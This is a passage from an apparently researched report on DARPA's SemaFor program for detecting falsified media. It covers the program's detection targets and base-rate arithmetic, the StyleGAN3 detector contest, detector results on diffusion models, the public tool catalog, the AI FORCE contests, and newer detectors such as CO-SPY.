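The first detection target only equals one of the image baselines, but reaching it on whole news stories would still have been progress because that baseline was for images alone. The audio baseline was already better than the final target, since an equal error rate of 4% means catching 96% of fakes while flagging 4% of genuine recordings. The two image figures probably come from different tests, because a single detector could produce both only if doubling its false alarms from 10% to 20% caught no additional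 fakes. The figure for people has no false alarm rate, so someone who called 60% of all videos fake at random would match it.

The remaining baselines measure other tasks. Entity recognition finds the names of people, places and organizations in a text, which is only a step toward noticing a contradiction about them. Camera identification links a photograph to a camera but doesn't show whether Bob Smith wrote the accompanying story. Sentiment analysis typically sorts text into positive and negative, but a malicious story can be positive in tone. Turek therefore had no direct baseline for judging authorship or malice.

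The table has no row for characterization and covers it only through prioritization, which it measures as "accuracy over degrees of malice". The slides do not give the number of degrees, so the percentages are hard to interpret. Random guessing would be right half the time with two equally common degrees, but only a fifth of the time with five. If 70% of the test items belonged to one degree, a system that always chose that degree would meet the Phase 1 target. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, whether the system confuses two neighboring degrees or classes the most dangerous item as harmless.

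The numbers are also an unclear measure of progress between phases, because the tests were meant to get harder as the targets rose. A system that caught 80% of false articles in the first phase and 80% of false collections in the third might have improved a great deal but still missed its target.

### Why analysts needed a ranking

How often an alarm is correct depends on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are false, as well as on the probability of detection and the false alarm rate. If the base rate is p, the probability of detection is D and the false alarm rate is F, the share of alarms that are correct is pD/(pD + (1 − p)F).

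This example is not DARPA's and assumes that 1% of items are fake, so 10,000 items include 100 fakes and 9,900 genuine items. A system that just meets the Phase 1 target flags 80 of the fakes and 990 of the genuine items, so about 7.5% of its alarms are correct. At the Phase 2 target, it flags 85 fakes and 792 genuine items, and about 9.7% of its alarms are correct. Even at the final target, with 90 fakes and 495 genuine items flagged, only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

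Most of that improvement comes from the lower false alarm rate. If the system caught 90% of fakes but still flagged 10% of genuine items, only 8.3% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 80% and flagged 5%, 13.9% would be. A system that catches 90% of fakes would need a false alarm rate of about 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Turek compared such tools to spam filters in his 2021 talk. The comparison works best where fakes are common. If half of all items were fake, about 95% of alarms at the final target would be correct, and a platform might reasonably let software act on them. If only 1% were fake, automatic removal would take down 495 genuine items for every 90 fakes. A person therefore has to check the alarms, and the order in which they are checked matters because there may be far more than anyone can read.

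DARPA's targets describe performance at one threshold, not the order of the items above it. Two systems with the same probability of detection and false alarm rate could therefore give different results to an analyst who has time for only 70 of the 585 items flagged at the final target. If one system's flagged items were in random order, 70 of them would include about 11 fakes. If the other scored half of all the fakes higher than 99.8% of the genuine items, its 70 highest-scoring items would include about 50 fakes.

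Even a perfect ranking by likelihood of falsification would put harmless retouched fashion photographs near the top, so the design also used characterization to rank items.

The evidence a system gives with each alarm affects how many alarms an analyst can check. If an unexplained alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 585 alarms take about 98 hours. If the system shows the two conflicting passages side by side and each check takes one minute, they take less than ten hours. A convincing explanation of a false alarm could also mislead the analyst, so the quality of the explanations matters as much as the time they save, but DARPA's table set no target for that quality.

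## What the program produced and how well it worked

SemaFor's best-documented result came from a 2021 experiment, when NVIDIA was preparing to release a new image generator, StyleGAN3. NVIDIA led one of the program's challenge teams, which tested detectors on new kinds of fakes. It is fairly easy to build a detector for a known generator, because developers can produce as many training examples as they need. A new generator is a harder and more realistic test, so NVIDIA gave forensic researchers a set of StyleGAN3 images before it published the code.

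### The StyleGAN3 experiment

The researchers could train their detectors on anything except StyleGAN3 images and the real pictures in the test. Luebke reports in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation* that NVIDIA supplied 27,000 photographs it had never released. The fakes came from two versions of StyleGAN3. Both the real and fake pictures showed human faces, faces in works of art, and animals. Some of the images of human faces were smaller, compressed copies, like those on social networks.

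The winning detector came from the Politecnico di Milano. *Detecting GAN-generated Images by Orthogonal Training of Multiple CNNs* (Mandelli, Bonettini and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of five neural networks. The team trained each on a different mixture of subjects, generators and compression, so that the five would tend to make different mistakes. Each network examines about 180 to 200 squares of an image, each 128 pixels wide. It labels the whole image synthetic if it classifies even one square as synthetic, and real otherwise. The system then averages the five networks' scores.

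NVIDIA's contest ranked detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the same AUC used in the person-of-interest tests. The curve plots the probability of detection against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The Milan system scored 0.9995 both overall and on resized and compressed human faces. Its lowest score was 0.992, on one group of faces from artworks. Another detector, GAN-Scanner, was correct up to 95% of the time.

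Averaging all five networks avoided two weaknesses found in individual ones. One network, trained only on animal faces and without compressed examples, scored about 0.42 on the resized and compressed human faces, which is worse than guessing. Another, trained only on human faces, scored about 0.6 on animals.

A detector with an AUC of 0.9995 must catch at least about 99% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%, because missing more would put the AUC below 0.9995. With the right threshold, the Milan system would therefore have beaten the program's final target of detecting 90% of fakes at that false alarm rate, although the target was for whole news stories and this test used single pictures.

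But the winner relied on signal traces, not errors of meaning. A square 128 pixels wide covers only a small part of a high-resolution portrait, so the networks could not compare one earring with the other. The rule that one synthetic square is enough to label an image synthetic resembles DARPA's argument that one inconsistency is enough, and both risk false alarms. When Mandelli and colleagues required 5, 10 or 25 synthetic squares, the detector raised fewer false alarms but missed more fakes. Luebke says some detectors in the collaboration might look for inconsistencies or asymmetries, but gives no separate results for them.

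StyleGAN3 images also differed less from the training data than the rules suggest. All five of the Milan training sets contained images from its predecessor, StyleGAN2, showing the same kinds of face. The experiment was therefore good evidence that a detector could keep working on the next version of a generator, but weaker evidence that it could do so after a change of technology.

### Diffusion models and compressed images

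That change came within a year with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. They could make a picture of almost anything from a written description. *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of four detectors on 12 generators. The Milan system was not one of the four detectors, but the same DARPA agreement funded both projects. The researchers trained the detectors on images from ProGAN, an early GAN, and tested them on 1,000 fakes from each generator and 5,000 real pictures. The table gives some of the results for the best detector.

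| Generator | Accuracy, original files | AUC, original files | Accuracy, resized and compressed | AUC, resized and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN (used in training) | 99.9% | 1.00 | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| StyleGAN3 | 91.2% | 0.995 | 58.3% | 0.944 |
| Stable Diffusion | 62.1% | 0.929 | 58.1% | 0.937 |
| DALL·E 2 | 51.9% | 0.949 | 50.0% | 0.644 |
| Average of all 12 | 75.8% | 0.928 | 61.5% | 0.908 |

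The results for original files overstate how well the detectors work. Cameras had compressed the real photographs, while the fakes came straight from the generators uncompressed, so a detector could do well partly by telling compressed files from uncompressed ones. For the harder test, Corvi and colleagues cropped every picture, shrank it to 200 by 200 pixels and compressed it.

The StyleGAN3 results show why a high AUC can mislead. After resizing and compression, the detector still ranked most fakes above most real pictures, but it was right only 58% of the time because the threshold from training no longer fell between the two groups. The ranking could still help an analyst decide which pictures to review first, but a platform that needs a yes-or-no answer would have to reset the threshold before using the detector.

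Corvi and colleagues averaged two versions of the detector, one trained on ProGAN and the other on a diffusion model, then recalibrated the combined detector with just two real and two fake images for each generator. Average accuracy on the resized and compressed pictures rose from 64.5% to 87.8%, though it reached only 66.9% for DALL·E 2. An analyst would often not know which generator to calibrate for.

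Other researchers found similar weaknesses. Cozzolino, Nagano and colleagues, who organized a later contest that included diffusion models, wrote that excellent published results usually come from ideal conditions and rarely hold up in real use. Compression can also make genuine pictures look fake. Gnutti, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) found that JPEG AI, a new standard that compresses images with neural networks, leaves traces much like those of an image generator.

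DARPA was right that ordinary processing could weaken low-level fingerprints. But Corvi and colleagues, who had funding from the program, took a view that was almost the reverse of its premise. They did not expect errors of meaning to be a lasting substitute for fingerprints. They acknowledged that the diffusion models of 2022 made mistakes with shadows, reflections and lighting, but predicted that new models would soon satisfy "all necessary semantic constraints". They thought even a visually perfect image could still carry traces of the process that made it.

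### The tool catalog

DARPA's public catalog, last updated on 19 March 2024, lists 17 tools. The table sorts them by their descriptions, some of which are very short.

| Medium | Tools | Task | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 6 | Four detect synthetic audio; two decide whether a named generator made it | Patterns in a spectrogram, a picture of the strength of each frequency over time |
| Images | 4 | Three detect generated pictures, one of which also names the type of generator; one finds pasted regions | Learned traces of generators (two tools); similarity to images StyleGAN2 can make (one); optical mismatches (one) |
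| News articles with images | 1 | Attributes an article to one of 30 outlets | Compression settings |
| Video | 1 | Detects deepfakes | Distortions from warping a face to fit |
| Text | 5 | Three detect machine-written text; one characterizes misinformation; one measures political bias in language models | Style and other learned patterns (three tools); outside knowledge (one); the models' behavior (one) |

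Twelve of the tools detect fakes, three attribute them and two deal with misinformation. Eleven of the tools appear to use traces in the signal. The tools are less varied than they look, because all six audio tools use the same kind of neural network and four of them differ only in how much sound they examine at once. Of the three attribution tools, only the news tool checks a stated source, which is the program's main meaning of attribution. The two audio attribution tools identify software instead.

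The StyleGAN2 tool gives the clearest evidence. It searches for the face closest to the suspect portrait that StyleGAN2 could produce, then shows the two side by side. A near-perfect match suggests that the generator made the picture, while a poor match suggests a real person. An analyst can judge the likeness without understanding the network, but the method focuses on one family of generators.

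The text tools are less tied to individual generators. One adapts to a new language model without labeled examples of its output. Another looks for when software takes over a Twitter account, because a change of style across many posts is easier to detect than artificial style in one short post. J-Guard combines existing detectors with the conventions of journalistic writing. Its developers report that its performance drops by as little as 7% on average when someone tries to disguise the text.

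Some of the image tools were already old in 2024. One was trained before StyleGAN3 and diffusion models appeared. The tool for finding pasted regions came from MediFor and used weights from December 2020. Another tool was based on a 2020 method, one of the four that Corvi and colleagues tested. In those tests, the method averaged 59.5% accuracy on original files and 55.8% on resized and compressed ones. The catalog version might do better or worse, but it was also trained on ProGAN images.

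Knowledge Card comes closest to the program's premise, because it uses facts about the world to assess a claim. DARPA had named checks across media as a key challenge, but no tool compares one medium with another, so none could detect a mismatch between a caption describing rain and a photograph showing sunshine.

The program may still have built such tools, because the catalog holds only what teams released, and DARPA restricted algorithms trained for government use. The catalog also leaves out Lockheed Martin's prototype. Secrecy probably does not fully explain the absence of such tools, since DARPA-funded researchers had openly published work on mismatched captions and photographs. Poor accuracy could be another reason. The models in *NewsCLIPpings* were not much better than guessing on difficult pairs, and a tool that inaccurate would be of little use to an analyst.

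### The missing evaluation results

PAR was meant to test the teams regularly against their targets, but DARPA does not appear to have published any results. According to the catalog, the video detector was designed for a fourth evaluation, so the program probably held at least four of the six that its schedule allowed.

The contractor Aptima (2025) describes itself as the program's lead for testing and evaluation. DARPA named PAR for that work in 2021, and it is unclear whether the two companies shared the role or one replaced the other. Aptima says SemaFor established standard methods and performance benchmarks for media forensics, but gives no scores.

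Without those scores, nobody outside the program can tell whether any system caught 90% of false news stories at a 5% false alarm rate. Their absence matters most for attribution and for ranking by malice, because no public experiment comparable to the StyleGAN3 contest covers either.

### After September 2024

The program's last public effort was a series of open contests, the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE). DARPA planned four for the summer of 2024:

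- May to June: distinguish AI-generated images from real ones, including real ones that someone had edited without AI.
- June: identify the model that generated an image.
- July: decide whether the person shown in a synthetic talking-head video was also the person controlling it.
- August: distinguish AI-generated audio from real audio.

The July contest shows how the problem had changed since 2019. By 2024 many people were using synthetic versions of themselves in video calls and training courses, so whether a video was synthetic was no longer a good indication of whether it was deceptive. DARPA's *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* examined whether software could tell an authorized avatar from an unauthorized one. Knowing who controls an avatar is useful but doesn't establish whether its use is authorized, because an actor may let a studio control his or her likeness.

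DARPA's August contest, *Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Audio*, also examined whether processing genuine speech made it harder to distinguish from fake speech, much the same problem that compression causes for images. None of the four contests involved finding contradictions between media. DARPA's contest pages list no winners or scores.

SemaFor ended in September 2024. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the agency then began moving the technology to other parts of the government and working with companies to sell it. In March 2025, DARPA announced a cooperative research agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes. DSRI would run AI FORCE, announce its results and award research grants at academic conferences.

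DARPA had already been looking for customers. Slides from its November event, *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), describe a partnership with a major news outlet and a company working with Hollywood, as well as workshops exploring commercial uses for "semantic technologies for analyzing media". The slide does not name SemaFor, but the quoted phrase closely matches the catalog's description of the program.

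In May 2025 Aptima announced a contract through DARPA's Commercial Strategy Office to find commercial uses for SemaFor's tools, according to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*. The article also quotes DARPA's fiscal 2025 budget request, in which the agency called purely statistical detection "insufficient", especially when a fake combines several media. DARPA was still making its original argument, although most of the tools it had released were statistical.

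These agreements are plans to adopt the tools and do not show that anyone uses them. DARPA's announcement names no agency or company that had put the tools into regular use. The best evidence of government interest is the Air Force laboratory's decision to pay to finish the Lockheed Martin prototype.

### The premise on newer generators

Generators still made semantic errors when the program ended. DARPA's November 2024 slides showed several, including one captioned "Horn penetrates man's head". But a few striking examples don't show how common such errors are, and a falsifier can discard a bad picture. It is more useful to ask whether detectors that look at content work on generators they were not trained on.

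Cheng, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *CO-SPY* on more than a million images from 22 diffusion models, including the recent FLUX. They compared detectors that look for pixel-level traces with detectors that analyze content, which they call semantic. The trace detectors averaged about 85% accuracy on untouched images, even from unfamiliar generators, but slight JPEG compression cut this by about 17%. Compression reduced the semantic detectors' accuracy by only about 2%. The semantic detectors did well on images from older models like the one in their training data, but their accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than guessing, on images from the latest models.

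On this evidence, DARPA's premise was half right. Content survives processing that destroys fingerprints, but detectors that learn the mistakes of one generator may be useless against the next one, a problem DARPA seems to have anticipated.

Cheng and colleagues then built a detector, CO-SPY, that uses both kinds of evidence. For content, it uses a version of CLIP to turn the picture into an embedding. During training, it also blends the embeddings of real and fake pictures in varying proportions and labels each blend by its proportions, which discourages the classifier from memorizing particular fakes. For traces, it passes the picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, and examines the difference between the original and the copy. Many generators end with a similar rebuilding step, so their images leave a characteristic difference. Another component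 sets the weight of each kind of evidence for each picture.

The team trained CO-SPY on fakes from a single generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its average accuracy over the 22 models was 87.1%, compared with 76.5% for the best existing detector. Used alone, the improved trace and semantic components beat that detector by only about 3% and 7%, respectively. On fakes from five websites, mixed with an equal number of real pictures, CO-SPY was right 77.4% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best rival. On one version of the Playground generator, however, it scored only 64.9%, while an older detector reached 77.6%.

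On a test with equal numbers of real and false items, SemaFor's targets for its three phases amount to accuracies of 85%, 88.5% and 92.5%. As a rough comparison, CO-SPY's result on the websites' images would fall below all three, although a better threshold might bring it closer.

"Semantic" also means something weaker in CO-SPY than it did in DARPA's plans. Cheng and colleagues give the number of fingers on a hand as an example of a semantic feature, but CO-SPY learns which embeddings tend to belong to fakes rather than counting fingers. Those embeddings may reflect a generator's visual style as much as any mistake. In *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, Cozzolino (2024) also found CLIP effective. Given only a handful of examples from one generator, a CLIP-based detector improved on earlier methods by 6% in AUC for unfamiliar generators and by 13% for degraded images.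 These results support using broad knowledge about images, but they do not show that fakes contain contradictions a person could point to.

Multimodal language models, which process pictures as well as text, come closer to Turek's original design. In *Evidence-Grounded Forensic Reasoning for Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation*, Yeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one on DGM4, a collection of image-text pairs in which some faces or words have been altered. The model describes the picture and analyzes the caption separately, then compares the two. It distinguishes a strong conflict, where the two cannot both be true, from a weak mismatch, where neither confirms nor rules out the other. It also has to point to the face or words that support its verdict. Yeh and colleagues report the best detection results so far on DGM4.

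The explanations need some caution because the model gives its verdict before its reasons. Its comparison of picture and caption may therefore justify a decision it has already made on other grounds. The training examples have the same weakness, since another language model wrote the evidence after receiving the correct answer. The team kept 50,000 of these explanations after filtering. Further training rewarded the model when the evidence it cited matched the place where it had located the manipulation. This makes an explanation easier for an analyst to check, but a model could still detect a fake from traces in the pixels and then describe it as an error of meaning.
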